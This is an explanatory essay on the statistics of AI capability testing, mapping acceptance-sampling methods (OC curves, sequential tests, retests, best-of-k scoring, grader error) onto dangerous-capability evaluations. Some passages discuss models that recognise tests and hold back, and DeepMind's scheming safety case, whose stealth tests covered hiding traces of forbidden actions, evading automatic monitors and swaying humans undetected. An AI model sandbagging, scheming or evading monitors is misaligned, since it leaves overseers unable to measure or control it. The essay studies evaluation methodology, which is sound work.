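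Adaptive testing can still be much more efficient than random prompting. Suppose a harmful answer comes up once in 100,000 random prompts, but a skilled campaign has a 50% chance of finding a way to produce it if one exists. Five independent campaigns would then have about a 3% chance of all missing it, while random prompting would need about 347,000 trials to bring the chance of a miss that low. This is why Kaur's boundary applies to random trials at a fixed rate, and she says it would move if someone showed that adaptive search scales better for rare harms.

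The calculation needs the campaign's success rate against a dangerous model, which evaluators have to measure on a reference model known to have the capability. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report the rate. If the model under test can recognise a test and hold back, the rate measured on the reference model will be too high, and the clean result will be weaker evidence than the formula indicates. The five campaigns may also miss the same behaviour, since testers trained in the same methods tend to try the same things. Because testers look for the worst behaviour they can find, a campaign's success rate does not show how often an ordinary user would meet that behaviour.

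## Stopping early, retesting and counting the best attempt

The plans so far fix the number of items before testing starts and use each result once. In practice, inspectors often stop early when the result is clear, and suppliers whose lots fail want a retest. AI evaluators commonly run a task many times and keep the best attempt. Each of these practices changes the OC curve, even if the developer publishes the same sample size and cut score.

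### A second sample only when needed

In *double sampling*, the inspector takes a small first sample and draws a second only if the first is inconclusive. The Department of Defense's 105E includes matching double plans for most of its single plans, but not for those that allow no defectives. The lamp buyer with lots of 1,000 and an AQL of 1% had a single plan that tested 80 lamps and allowed at most 2 dim ones. Under the matching double plan, she tests 50 lamps. She accepts the lot if none is dim and rejects it if 3 or more are. If she finds 1 or 2, she tests another 50 and accepts the lot if the two samples contain at most 3 dim lamps in total.

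The lot can pass in three ways, so the probability of acceptance is

L = P(0) + P(1) · P(at most 2) + P(2) · P(at most 1),

where every term is a binomial probability for a sample of 50. The *average sample number*, the expected number of items tested at a given true quality, is 50 plus another 50 times the chance that she needs the second sample.

| True percentage defective | Chance of passing, single plan | Chance of passing, double plan | Average lamps tested, double plan |
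|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 98% | 69 |
| 3% | 57% | 63% | just under 80 |
| 5% | 23% | 26% | 73 |
| 10% | 1% | 1% | 55 |

The two curves are close but not identical. She saves the most on lots that are very good or very bad, and almost nothing on lots in between, because those usually require the second sample.

The Department of Defense also offered multiple plans, with up to seven samples, each about a quarter of the single sample size. These usually need fewer items still, on average, but are harder to administer. Like the OC curve, the average sample number depends on the true quality. ISO's 2026 edition no longer prints OC or average sample number curves, but explains how users can construct both for their own plan.

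### Wald's sequential test

Abraham Wald extended this idea with the *sequential probability ratio test* (SPRT), in which the inspector decides after every item whether to stop. *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Wald, 1945) sets out the theory. *Sequential Method of Sampling for Deciding Between 2 Courses of Action* (Wald, 1945), a companion paper for a wider audience, starts from the same two risk points as a fixed plan.

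In the earlier AI example, the level to clear is p₁ = 40%, the threshold is p₂ = 50%, and both risks are 5%. After each task, the evaluator updates the *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of the results so far if the model's true success rate is 50%, divided by their probability if it is 40%. The ratio starts at 1. A solved task multiplies it by 0.50/0.40, or 1.25, and a failed task multiplies it by 0.50/0.60, or 0.833.

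With α for the false-alarm risk and β for the missed-crossing risk, Wald's two stopping bounds are

A = (1 − β)/α and B = β/(1 − α).

Here the evaluator declares the threshold crossed when the ratio reaches A = 19, declares it not crossed when the ratio falls to B = 1/19, and otherwise runs another task.

Each success multiplies the ratio by 1.25 and each failure by 0.833. If the model's true success rate is 40%, the average multiplier is 0.4 × 1.25 + 0.6 × 0.833 = 1, so the ratio behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with $1 and makes only fair bets. The bounds control the errors because such a gambler has at most a 1 in 19 chance of ever reaching $19.

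The evaluator only needs to count solved tasks. Taking logarithms shows that the ratio reaches 19 when at least 0.45n + 7.3 tasks are solved, and falls to 1/19 when at most 0.45n − 7.3 are solved. After 100 tasks, 53 or more solved would mean "crossed" and 37 or fewer would mean "not crossed". The earliest possible verdicts come after 14 successes in a row or 17 failures in a row.

The OC curve needs an extra quantity, h, which depends on the true success rate p through the equation

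p · (p₂/p₁)^h + (1 − p) · ((1 − p₂)/(1 − p₁))^h = 1.

The probability of the verdict "not crossed" is then

L(p) = (A^h − 1) / (A^h − B^h).

At 40%, h is 1 and L is 0.95. At 50%, h is −1 and L is 0.05. The average sample number is the average change in the logarithm of the ratio by the end of the test, divided by its average change per task:

E(n) = [L ln B + (1 − L) ln A] / [p ln(p₂/p₁) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p₂)/(1 − p₁))].

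At 40%, the numerator is −2.650 and the denominator is −0.0201, which gives about 132 tasks. Near 45%, both become zero, so we use the limit, −ln A · ln B divided by the average squared change per task, which gives 213 tasks.

| True success rate | Chance of "crossed" | Average number of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | under 0.1% | 49 |
| 40% | 5% | 132 |
| 42.5% | 19% | 183 |
| 45% | 50% | 213 |
| 47.5% | 82% | 181 |
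| 50% | 95% | 130 |
| 60% | over 99.9% | 48 |

The fixed plan of 265 tasks has nearly the same curve, with a 20% chance of "crossed" when the model's true success rate is 42.5% and a 78% chance when it is 47.5%. The sequential test gives about the same protection with, on average, half as many tasks when the true rate is at either risk point and a fifth as many when it is well away from both. Wald's formulas ignore the small amount by which the likelihood ratio jumps past a bound, so the true averages are a few tasks higher and the true error rates slightly lower.

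Wald and Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no test with the same two risks needs fewer observations on average than the sequential probability ratio test at the two chosen levels. The guarantee does not hold between those levels. If the developer cuts both risks to 0.1%, the fixed plan needs about 936 tasks. The sequential test averages about 340 at either chosen level but about 1,170 midway between them.

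The sequential test suits a developer that wants a stricter limit on missed crossings than on false alarms. With a 1% risk of a missed crossing and a 5% risk of a false alarm, it takes an average of 143 tasks for a dangerous model at 50% and 207 for a model at 40%, compared with 388 for the fixed plan. Most of the extra testing is on models that the test goes on to clear.

### Running out of tasks, and peeking

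Wald's test has no fixed maximum number of tasks. For a model at 45%, roughly 30% of tests would still be undecided after 265 tasks. A developer with a limited supply of tasks therefore has to decide beforehand how to treat an undecided test. If it counts as a crossing, the risk of missing a model at 50% stays within 5%, because evaluators clear a model only when the ratio reaches the lower bound. This rule also causes more false alarms, about 14% for a model at 40% if the cap is 265 tasks and about 7% if it is 400.

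Checking the results early without a rule like Wald's invalidates the test's planned error rates. Suppose a developer runs the 265-task test but checks after the first 20 tasks, and stops with "not crossed" if the model has solved fewer than 45% of them. That first check alone would miss a model with a true success rate of 50% a quarter of the time. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of ways to shorten AI benchmarks, states that reliable early stopping requires a valid sequential rule. It also warns that comparing two close models may take almost the full benchmark, similar to the 213 tasks in the middle of the table.

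Because the stopping point of a sequential test depends on the results, repeated tests of the same model can end at different points. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (2026) lists this as a threat to reproducibility. A published verdict should therefore include the bounds and the full sequence of results. The tasks also need to be in random order, since several easy ones at the start could push the ratio to the upper bound.

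### Sequential rules in AI testing

*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) uses Wald's test to check whether an AI agent, a model that carries out multi-step work with software tools, has got worse after an update. In the worked example, an agent should pass at a 90% success rate and fail at 80%, with a 5% risk of failing the good agent and a 10% risk of passing the degraded one. According to Bhardwaj, a fixed test needs 109 trials, while the sequential test needs an average of 52 if the agent is fine and 34 if it has degraded.

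The figure of 34 looks too low. For a degraded agent, the average of the two log bounds, weighted by how often the test reaches each, is 0.9 × 2.890 − 0.1 × 2.251, or 2.376. The average change per trial is 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.9) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.1), or 0.0444. Dividing the first by the second gives about 54 trials, and the healthy agent also needs about 54. The fixed-test figure is also wrong. Bhardwaj's printed formula gives about 190 trials because it includes a factor of 2 that belongs to a comparison between two versions. The formula for a single success rate gives about 101. The sequential test therefore saves about half the trials for both agents, not the 52% and 69% that Bhardwaj claims.

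Bhardwaj also reports that sequential testing cut the number of trials by 78% in experiments. Reductions that large are possible when the agent is far from the boundary. For example, an agent that never failed would pass after 20 trials.

AgentAssay's fixed-size tests can also return "inconclusive". If an agent succeeds in 45 of 50 trials against a required 85%, the result is inconclusive because the confidence interval extends below 85%, whereas 180 successes in 200, the same rate, would pass. The third verdict avoids forcing a decision on weak evidence, but a capability test still needs a default action for inconclusive results. Keeping the stronger safeguards on until the result is clear would fit the priority on avoiding missed crossings.

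Error settings that suit one sequential test can be wrong for another. *ConSol* (Lee, Qi and colleagues, 2025) repeatedly samples a model's answers to the same question and uses Wald's test to stop once one answer is clearly the most common. This used 64% to 89% fewer tokens than always drawing 40 answers. To achieve this, the method sets β close to 1 − α, because giving up early on a question with no dominant answer does little harm. In a capability test, that setting would put the lower bound on the likelihood ratio at almost 1, so a failure on the first task would end the test with "not crossed".

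Evaluators may also have to stop for reasons unrelated to the results, such as running out of budget. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026) describes a procedure that allows this. It tests whether the difference between two versions of a model lies above a chosen margin, below the corresponding negative margin, or between them. Several tests run on the same data, each with its own running total of bets, like the gambler's money above. A test rejects its hypothesis when its total reaches 2/α. The chance of any wrong decision stays at or below α however the labelling stops, though stopping early can leave the evaluators with no decision.

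### Stopping when the estimate is precise

*Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) proposes a different kind of rule. Its software, optstop, comes from the UK AI Security Institute and stops testing when the 97% credible interval for the success rate is narrower than a set width, which was 5 percentage points by default in the experiments. The interval contains the true success rate with 97% probability, given the data and a prior. In nine trial settings, each with about 200 questions asked 10 times, the rule would have removed between 57% and 97% of the trials. Scores from the remaining trials differed from the full scores by 0.6 percentage points on average and by 2.2 at most.

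This rule stops once the success rate is known precisely enough, whereas Wald's test stops once there is enough evidence to decide which side of the threshold the rate is on, so the two can need very different numbers of tasks. With independent tasks and a 50% threshold, a model with a 10% success rate needs about 680 tasks before its interval is 5 points wide, but Wald's test would clear it after about 21. A model at 48% could end with an interval from 45.5% to 50.5%, which is narrow enough for optstop to stop but includes the threshold, so it does not settle whether the model has crossed. A developer that wants a verdict from optstop has to add a cut score and work out the OC curve of the two rules together.

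When successes are rare, a run of failures can quickly narrow the interval around zero. With a uniform prior, 81 failures in a row bring its width under 5 points, and a model that succeeds 1% of the time would fail 81 times in a row 44% of the time. To guard against this, Pilditch made optstop multiply the interval's width by 5 when the estimated rate is below 1%. Under the uniform prior, that raises the required run of failures to 416, which a 1% model would produce only 1.5% of the time. The weakest model in the nine settings scored about 5%, so they did not exercise this safeguard, but Pilditch tested it separately.

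### Trying again after a failure

A supplier whose lot fails may want to submit the same lot again. If the lot has probability L of passing each time and the inspector draws a fresh random sample, the chance that it passes at least once in k submissions is

1 − (1 − L)^k.

A lot with a 10% chance of passing on one submission has a 27% chance of passing at least once in three. Under the lamp buyer's plan, lots that are 6.5% defective pass 10% of the time when submitted once. If the supplier may submit each lot three times, lots that are about 8.2% defective pass 10% of the time, although the written plan has not changed.

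An AI developer can do the same thing without intending to deceive anyone. A model gets the verdict "crossed", someone finds a fault in the test set-up, and the team fixes it and runs the test again. Faults in tests that end in "not crossed" get less attention. If the chance of missing a model at the threshold is 5% per test, the chance of missing it at least once is 14% over three tests and 40% over ten.

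Industrial standards allow suppliers to resubmit a rejected lot only under certain conditions. The 1963 revision of the Department of Defense's military standard required the supplier to re-examine every unit and remove or correct the defective ones before resubmitting the lot. The responsible authority then chose normal or tightened inspection. ISO lists resubmitted lots among the uses of its limiting-quality plans, which are based on the consumer's risk.

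*MIL-PRF-19500P*, the US military specification for semiconductor devices, is stricter. A lot that fails certain tests may be resubmitted only once, and only if the manufacturer has analysed the failed devices, shown that rescreening can remove the defect, and rescreened the whole lot. The second sample is twice as large and must contain no failures. Some failures, such as weak wire bonds, rule out resubmission.

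Doubling the sample makes a large difference. Suppose the rescreening changed nothing under the earlier plan, which tests 22 items and allows no defectives.

| True percentage defective | One test | Same test again after a failure | Double sample after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80% | 96% | 93% |
| 10% | 9.8% | 19% | 10.7% |

The double sample accepts most of the good lots that failed by bad luck and barely raises the chance that a bad lot passes. A developer could use the same principle by allowing one retest, on fresh tasks, with a larger sample and a stricter cutoff.

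Sometimes inspectors retest a lot that nobody has repaired, to check whether the first inspection was wrong. Rules from the US Defense Logistics Agency (DLA) require government inspectors to reinspect such lots at the same AQL and severity as before, then compare the two results. In one of DLA's worked examples, the plan called for rejecting a lot at 2 defects. The first inspection found 2 and the second found 6. The limit for a count of 2 was 7, so the results were comparable and the original rejection stood. Under these rules, the second sample is a check on the first inspection, and the supplier can't simply use the better result.

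Developers could adopt that rule directly. The first verdict would stand unless the retest differed by more than chance would explain, and the developer would publish every run. When there is no reason to distrust any of the runs, pooling them is better than choosing among them. Pooling three runs of 265 tasks gives one test of 795 tasks, with a much steeper curve than any single run.

### Counting the best attempt

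In best-of-k scoring, the evaluators let the model try k times and declare a crossing if any attempt succeeds. This has the opposite effect to resubmission. It raises the crossing curve, so the rule misses fewer dangerous models and flags more harmless ones. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k, which AI researchers call *pass@k*.

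| Chance of success per attempt | 5 attempts | 10 attempts | 30 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 10% | 26% |
| 5% | 23% | 40% | 79% |
| 10% | 41% | 65% | 96% |

The same thing happens when evaluators repeat a whole test and keep the highest score. With 20 tasks and a cut of 3, a model with a 10% success rate gets the verdict "crossed" 32% of the time in one run and 69% of the time on the best of three. If the developer raises the cut to 6, the best of three flags a model at 10% about 3% of the time and one at 30% about 93% of the time. But three runs use 60 attempts, and a single 60-task test with a cut of 12 makes fewer errors, flagging the same two models 1.5% and 97% of the time. If the threshold is a success rate, keeping only the best run discards useful information from the other runs.

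Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 reports one result that depended on whether the best or the mean score was counted. On a text-based reinforcement learning task that tested AI research skill, the model's best score passed the threshold but its mean score did not.

Anthropic had also tested several *snapshots*, or checkpoints, of the model, and took several samples from each on multi-step tasks. Its final assessment included every score that any snapshot achieved. Anthropic described this approach as conservative, and it does make a missed crossing less likely. But the best score tends to rise with the number of attempts even if the model stays the same. If scores vary normally from attempt to attempt, a model whose average is two standard deviations below a threshold has an even chance of passing it at least once in 30 attempts. Outsiders therefore need the number of attempts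 as well as the best score to draw the curve.

### Which statistic fits which threat

Pilditch writes that even one success in k attempts shows a qualitatively different capability from consistent failure. This is right if the question is whether the model can do the task at all, but how dangerous that capability is depends on what happens to the user when an attempt fails.

Best-of-k scoring is appropriate when an attacker can easily retry and recognise success. For example, someone looking for a flaw in a program on their own computer can run the model overnight and check each attempt automatically. If each attempt independently has a 5% chance of success, 14 attempts give them a better than even chance of succeeding at least once. The right k is the number of attempts the attacker can make, which may be far more than the evaluators ran.

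Against a live network, each failure may alert the defenders. Suppose a failed attempt ends the campaign with probability d, and the attacker otherwise keeps trying. The chance of eventual success is

p / (p + (1 − p)d).

If each attempt has a p = 5% chance of success and attempts continue until one succeeds or a failure ends the campaign, the chance of eventual success is 34% if one failure in ten ends the campaign, 10% if half do, and 5% if every failure does. As detection becomes more certain, the right statistic moves from the best attempt's result towards the average result.

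The average also fits a user who can't tell good answers from bad ones. A novice with 30 different protocols for making a pathogen, one of which would work, has no easy way to find it and would pick it at random 1 time in 30. An expert with a laboratory could rule out many of them, so the best-of-k figure is more accurate for that user.

Both the mean and the best score are relevant to the automation of research. The threshold behind Anthropic's reinforcement learning task is the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. A company can keep the best of 30 training runs and discard the rest, which favours the best score if attempts take little time and compute and the results are easy to measure. But much of a researcher's work is a long chain of dependent steps, and nobody checks every one. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time completes 20 steps without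 an error only 36% of the time. Since Anthropic's wording concerns the whole job, the mean seems the better guide, though the best score is a warning of what the model can do when the work is easy to check.

Developers could avoid committing to one statistic by publishing the number of successes and attempts for each task. An overall average is not enough to calculate pass@k. Suppose a model succeeds in 5% of its attempts across 100 tasks. If it has a 5% chance on every task, 30 attempts at each would solve about 79. If it always solves 5 tasks and never solves the other 95, 30 attempts at each would still solve only 5.

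## What the horizontal axis measures: true capability, task populations and grader errors

Every curve so far has had a true success rate on its horizontal axis, but a model has several such rates. One is its average on the 100 tasks that a developer owns, and another is its average on all the tasks of that kind that anyone might write. The rate also depends on who grades the attempts and on what the evaluators did to get the best out of the model. Someone who calculates the curve for one of these rates and applies the verdict to another can be badly wrong, even if every binomial sum is correct.

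### One lot, or the process that made it

Quality engineers have names for the first ambiguity. *Types of Sampling Plans*, a page in SAS's statistical software manual, distinguishes type A sampling, in which the sample represents one finite lot, from type B sampling, in which it represents a series of lots or the process that makes them. The type A curve depends on D, the number of defectives in the lot, and comes from the hypergeometric distribution. The type B curve depends on p, the share of defectives that the process produces, and comes from the binomial distribution. Dodge and Romig used the two distributions for the same purposes.

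With 20 lamps from a lot of 1,000, the choice between the binomial and hypergeometric distributions hardly mattered. Minitab's *Data considerations for Attributes Acceptance Sampling* accepts the binomial if the lot is at least ten times as large as the sample, or if the lots come from an ongoing process. *Improved binomial and Poisson approximations to the Type-A operating characteristic function* (Chukhrova and Johannssen, 2019) found the usual approximations to the type A curve inadequate and proposed better ones.

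The difference is largest when the inspector tests everything. If she checks all 1,000 lamps in a lot and allows 50 dim ones, her type A curve is the ideal step, but her type B curve still slopes. If a process makes 6% of its lamps dim, about 10% of its lots will have 50 or fewer dim lamps and pass. She is right to pass those lots, but she would be wrong to conclude that the process makes at most 5% of its lamps dim.

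Göb and colleagues treat the lot and the process as separate targets of assessment, with the lot as a segment of the process. Their model assumes a stable process, in which every item has the same chance of being defective.

### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

A set of test tasks is like a lot, and whoever writes the tasks is like the process that produces it. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, NIST AI 800-3) draws the corresponding distinction for AI tests. *Benchmark accuracy* is a model's expected performance on one fixed set of questions. *Generalized accuracy* is its expected performance on all potential questions similar to those in the set.

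Running the whole benchmark removes task-sampling error from the estimate of benchmark accuracy, just as inspecting every lamp does for a lot. The error remains in the estimate of accuracy on the wider task population, because the benchmark is itself a sample. Running each task once still doesn't give the exact benchmark accuracy because, unlike a lamp, a model may pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next.

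Suppose a benchmark has K tasks and the evaluators run each one m times. Let θ be the model's chance of solving a particular task, W the average of θ(1 − θ) over tasks, and B the variance of θ from task to task. Then the variance of the score is

W/(Km) as a measure of benchmark accuracy, and

B/K + W/(Km) as a measure of generalized accuracy.

Rerunning the same tasks shrinks W/(Km), but only adding new tasks shrinks B/K. If a model has a 90% chance of solving each task in one half of the population and a 10% chance of solving each task in the other half, its generalized accuracy is 50%, W is 0.09 and B is 0.16.

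| Runs of a 100-task benchmark | Standard error for benchmark accuracy | Standard error for generalized accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 points | 5.0 points |
| 10 | 0.9 points | 4.1 points |
| Unlimited | 0 | 4.0 points |

If the threshold is a generalized accuracy of 50% and the cut score is 45%, evaluators would miss this model 14% of the time with a single run. With unlimited reruns they would still miss it about 10% of the time, because the benchmark would sometimes contain too few of the tasks the model usually gets right.

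Keller and colleagues tested 22 leading language models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (hard science questions), the reasoning tasks of BIG-Bench Hard, and the multilingual Global-MMLU Lite. The usual method treats all the question scores as one simple sample and divides their standard deviation by √n. According to NIST's *New Report*, which summarizes the work, this gives valid intervals for generalized accuracy but needlessly wide ones for benchmark accuracy. The table shows why, since the usual method would give 5 points for a single run in both columns. The summary also notes that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy without differing significantly in generalized accuracy. A developer could then truthfully report that one model beat another on the test, even if there was only weak evidence that it would do so on new questions.

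Their preferred method is a *generalized linear mixed model*. In its simplest form,

log-odds that model i solves question j = aᵢ − dⱼ,

where aᵢ is the ability of the model and dⱼ is the difficulty of the question. The method treats the difficulties as random draws from a distribution, usually a bell curve, and estimates its spread from the data. Averaging the chance of success over that distribution gives the generalized accuracy. On the three benchmarks this produced estimates similar to simple averages, with narrower intervals. The narrower intervals depend on further assumptions, including the shape of the distribution, though the fitted model provides some ways of checking them.

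The fit also splits the variation in results into variation between questions (B) and within them (W). Some of the tested models averaged about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one with word problems about small tables and one on judging whether arguments are valid. On the table problems, their results varied more from question to question (larger B) and less between attempts at the same question (smaller W). New questions would therefore improve an estimate of generalized accuracy more on the table problems, while reruns would help relatively more on the arguments. The difficulty labels given by question writers were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models, which is a reason for caution when selecting tasks by judgement.

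A capability threshold normally concerns generalized accuracy, because attackers are not limited to the developer's 100 tasks. Benchmark accuracy is the right measure for checking whether an update has changed a model's results on the same tasks. But the formula for generalized accuracy assumes that the tasks are a random sample of the population, and nobody has a list of all possible cyberattacks. Evaluators write the tasks that they know how to write and can grade, much as an inspector might take lamps only from the top of the crate. The population of tasks "similar to those in the benchmark" may therefore be much narrower than the one the threshold is meant to cover.

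### Tasks that come in families

The formulas above treat tasks as independent draws, but test writers often produce them in families. Five hacking tasks may share the same kind of software flaw, and a model that can exploit it in one task will probably do so in the other four. The earlier account of rare-event tests allowed for such families by dividing the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, and the same divisor applies to any pass-or-fail test.

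In a family of m tasks, let each have success probability p, and let any two have correlation ρ. The variance of the number solved is the sum of m variances, each p(1 − p), and m(m − 1) covariances, each ρp(1 − p). It therefore equals

m p(1 − p) · [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

*When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) proves this for repeated answers by one model to the same question. The term in brackets is the *design effect*, which the survey statistician Leslie Kish defined as the actual variance divided by the variance under simple random sampling. The number of tasks divided by the design effect is the *effective sample size*.

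A test of 100 tasks in 20 families of 5, with a correlation of 0.5 within each family, has a design effect of 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3, so it is about as precise as one with 33 independent tasks. The table shows how often a rule with a cut of 45 out of 100 returns "crossed", using the normal approximation for the correlated tasks.

| True success rate | 100 independent tasks | 100 tasks in 20 families |
|---|---|---|
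| 30% | 0.1% | 3% |
| 40% | 18% | 30% |
| 45% | 54% | 52% |
| 50% | 86% | 74% |
| 60% | 99.9% | 97% |

The curve flattens around the cut, so both kinds of error become more common. With a 50% threshold, the rate of missed crossings rises from 14% to 26%. The developer who needed 268 independent tasks to separate 40% from 50% would need about 800 tasks grouped into 160 families.

Adding tasks to existing families adds very little to the effective sample size. With 20 families of 50 tasks each, the test has 1,000 tasks but an effective sample size of only 39. The upper limit here is 40, the number of families divided by the within-family correlation ρ. To exceed it, the developer has to write new families.

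*DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark for recommending industrial maintenance, shows how large the effect can be. It has about 45 questions for each underlying maintenance rule, and across 30 models the correlation within a rule averaged 0.896. The design effect was therefore about 40, so thousands of questions carried as much information as roughly 130 independent ones. At a score of 75%, accounting for this correlation widened the 95% margin of error from 1.2 points to 7.5, and three leading models that had scored within a point of one another could no longer be statistically distinguished.

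*KinyaMed* (Bayizere, 2026) describes an even more extreme case, from a project to judge the urgency of patients' messages in Kinyarwanda. A program had expanded nine sentences into an evaluation set of 17,942 rows. The project's release check counts distinct sentences, so it returned no verdict.

When families differ in size, the correct size to use in the simple formula is the average size of the family that a randomly chosen *task* belongs to. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) recommends the average family size as a reasonable approximation. That works if sizes are similar, but it understates the design effect if a few families are very large, because most tasks then belong to those families. *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026) examines a collection of news documents with 3 to 197 sentences each. The average document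 has 14.8 sentences, but the average sentence is in a document of 26.4. With a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 2.4 using the first number and 3.5 using the second.

The same paper shows that the design effect can change with the cutoff. It compares samples of single sentences with samples of whole documents for estimating how often a sentence's score falls below a cutoff. Sampling documents reduced the effective sample size by a factor of 3.1 when the cutoff was set to include 80% of scores, 2.1 at 90%, and 1.6 at 95%. An evaluator who gives partial credit and then applies a cutoff to each score should therefore estimate the correlation at that cutoff, because an estimate made at another cutoff, or for the average score, may be wrong.

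### When the grader makes mistakes

A wrong grade does not just add noise. It moves the curve, because the grader replaces the true success rate with a different one. Let s be the share of successful attempts that the grader recognises and f the share of failed attempts that it passes by mistake. A model with true rate p then has the apparent rate

p′ = s·p + f·(1 − p) = f + (s − f)·p.

If the grader misses 20% of successes and passes 5% of failures (s = 0.80, f = 0.05), a true rate of 50% appears as 0.05 + 0.75 × 0.50 = 42.5%. The next table applies these error rates to a test in which the threshold counts as crossed when the grader marks at least 50 of 100 independent tasks as solved.

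| True success rate | Apparent rate | "Crossed", perfect grader | "Crossed", this grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 35% | 3% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 42.5% | 54% | 8% |
| 60% | 50% | 98% | 54% |
| 70% | 57.5% | over 99.9% | 95% |

At the threshold, the rule triggers about 8% of the time instead of 54%. The developer has effectively raised its cutoff by ten percentage points without changing the written rule.

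The two kinds of mistake cancel at a true rate of f/(f + 1 − s), which is 20% here. Models above that rate look weaker than they are, and models below it look stronger. The overstatement at low rates is especially damaging to rules that declare a threshold crossed after a single success. A model that can solve nothing would still have an apparent rate of 5%, and a test of 22 tasks would flag it 68% of the time. In tests for rare harms, a stricter grader can also change what evaluators are able to detect. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* points out that counting borderline answers as harmful raises the measured rate, which can lift it above the level below which clean results are uninformative, but the test then measures a broader kind of answer.

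If s and f are known, the developer can convert the threshold to the apparent scale and set its cut there. Grader errors still increase the number of tasks needed, because the apparent gap between any two models is only s − f times the true gap. True rates of 40% and 50% appear as 35% and 42.5%, and separating them with 5% risks takes about 454 tasks instead of 265.

In practice s and f are not known. *Noisy but Valid* provides a test for this situation. It starts from the assumption that the model is at or above the limit, and clears the model only if the evidence against that is strong. People grade a small set of the model's answers and a language model grades the same set, which gives estimates of s and f. The language model then grades a much larger set of N answers. With a threshold T and a 5% limit on missed crossings, the model passes if its apparent rate is below

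T′ − 1.645 · √( T′(1 − T′)/N + T²·s(1 − s)/n₁ + (1 − T)²·f(1 − f)/n₀ ),

where T′ = f + (s − f)T, and n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of true successes and true failures in the hand-graded set. The first term under the root is the ordinary sampling error. The other two allow for uncertainty about the grader, so the cut falls when few hand grades are available.

The paper proves that the chance of wrongly clearing a model is at most the chosen limit plus an error that shrinks as both sets grow. It presents this as a guarantee for finite samples, but the theorem does not quantify the error, which may not be negligible with a few dozen hand grades. The proof relies on normal approximations, which the authors expect to be less precise for rare events and very small hand-graded sets.

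The cost is easiest to see in an example. Take the grader above, a threshold of 50%, 10,000 machine-graded attempts and 100 hand-graded ones, and a model whose true rate is 40%. By the paper's formulas:

- If s and f were known exactly, the test would clear this model almost every time.
- With s and f estimated from the 100 hand grades, it clears the model 69% of the time.
- With the 100 hand grades alone and no machine grading, it would clear the model 64% of the time.

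So ten thousand machine grades add five percentage points. The paper calls the distance between the first two results the "Oracle Gap". It also derives the condition under which machine grading helps at all, which is that

(s − f)² > [ T²·s(1 − s)/p + (1 − T)²·f(1 − f)/(1 − p) ] / [ p(1 − p) ].

The left side is 0.56 and the right side 0.50, so this grader is barely worth using. To keep both risks at 5%, the developer would need about 240 hand grades in addition to the machine ones, compared with 265 hand grades alone. By the same formula, a grader that recognised 95% of successes and passed 2% of failures would cut the number to about 50, though those 50 would include only one or two grader mistakes from which to estimate the error rates. In the paper's experiments on toxic comments, hate speech and unsafe answers, competing methods that use the machine grades to sharpen an estimate, without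 modelling the grader's errors, usually cleared more safe models. The experiments did not cover long agentic tasks, where even experts may disagree about partial success.

Asking the same model to grade an answer again does little to correct its errors, because a model that misreads an answer tends to misread it every time. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) had language models rate each answer ten times and calculated how many independent ratings those ten were equivalent to. For the model with the most correlated ratings, the result was 1.116, and twenty ratings would raise it only to 1.123. Even for the model with the least correlated ratings, twenty would be equivalent to fewer than two independent ratings.

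Grader errors can also depend on which model wrote the answer. The UK's AI Security Institute notes evidence that automatic graders favour longer answers, certain styles and keywords, and answers from models of their own family. If so, s and f differ between tested models, and a developer cannot reuse the values measured on last year's model. The institute proposes a Bayesian version of the regression models described above, which estimates the grader's quality and the tested model's performance together.

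### When the tasks stand in for something else

With many independent tasks and a perfect grader, evaluators would know the model's success rate on that kind of task. But no calculation with n and c can show whether a low rate rules out the dangerous capability.

Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, its leading model in 2025, is a detailed public attempt at this step. A *safety case* is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. DeepMind's case concerned *scheming*, in which a model covertly pursues aims that its developer did not intend. DeepMind argued that to do severe harm through scheming, a model would need stealth at the level of the best humans and at least a basic awareness of its own situation. It then tested for both and argued that the model did not meet these requirements.

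*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examined the evidence behind that safety case. Five tests compared the model with humans on stealth, including covering up the traces of a forbidden action and wording prohibited content so that an automatic monitor would miss it. Eleven tests covered situational awareness, and DeepMind counted the model as lacking it if it failed to reach a set pass rate. DeepMind called its thresholds "somewhat arbitrary" and acknowledged that its human baselines were few and noisy.

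For each claim, the reviewers judged how much more likely the results would be if the claim were true than if it were false. They graded this in words because they thought numerical likelihoods would be too subjective and the tests were not independent. They found moderate support, which was below their highest grade, for two narrow claims: that the model did not reliably show top human stealth on DeepMind's stealth tasks, and that it did not reliably show the particular behaviours in the awareness tests. They found only weak support for the broader claims that it lacked the stealth and the awareness that would matter in deployment.

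Much of the difference comes from rival explanations. A model could fail the awareness tests because it gave up too early or used its tools badly. It could also have gained awareness in ways the tests did not cover, such as from documents an operator supplies or memory built up over many sessions. These explanations predict the same failures as a true lack of awareness, so the failures do little to distinguish between them. The reviewers judged two of the stealth tests to be weak evidence *against* DeepMind's claim. One of the two measured persuasion more than stealth, and in it models swayed human decisions without detection between 35% and 56% of the time.

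Nine of the eleven awareness tests also belonged to one family, in which the model had to notice that it could not finish its task without changing a configuration file. The reviewers estimated that there were about three distinct tests. The effective sample size for an average score could be even smaller. If results on the nine were perfectly correlated, it would be 11²/(9² + 1 + 1), or about 1.5, because the nine would dominate the average.

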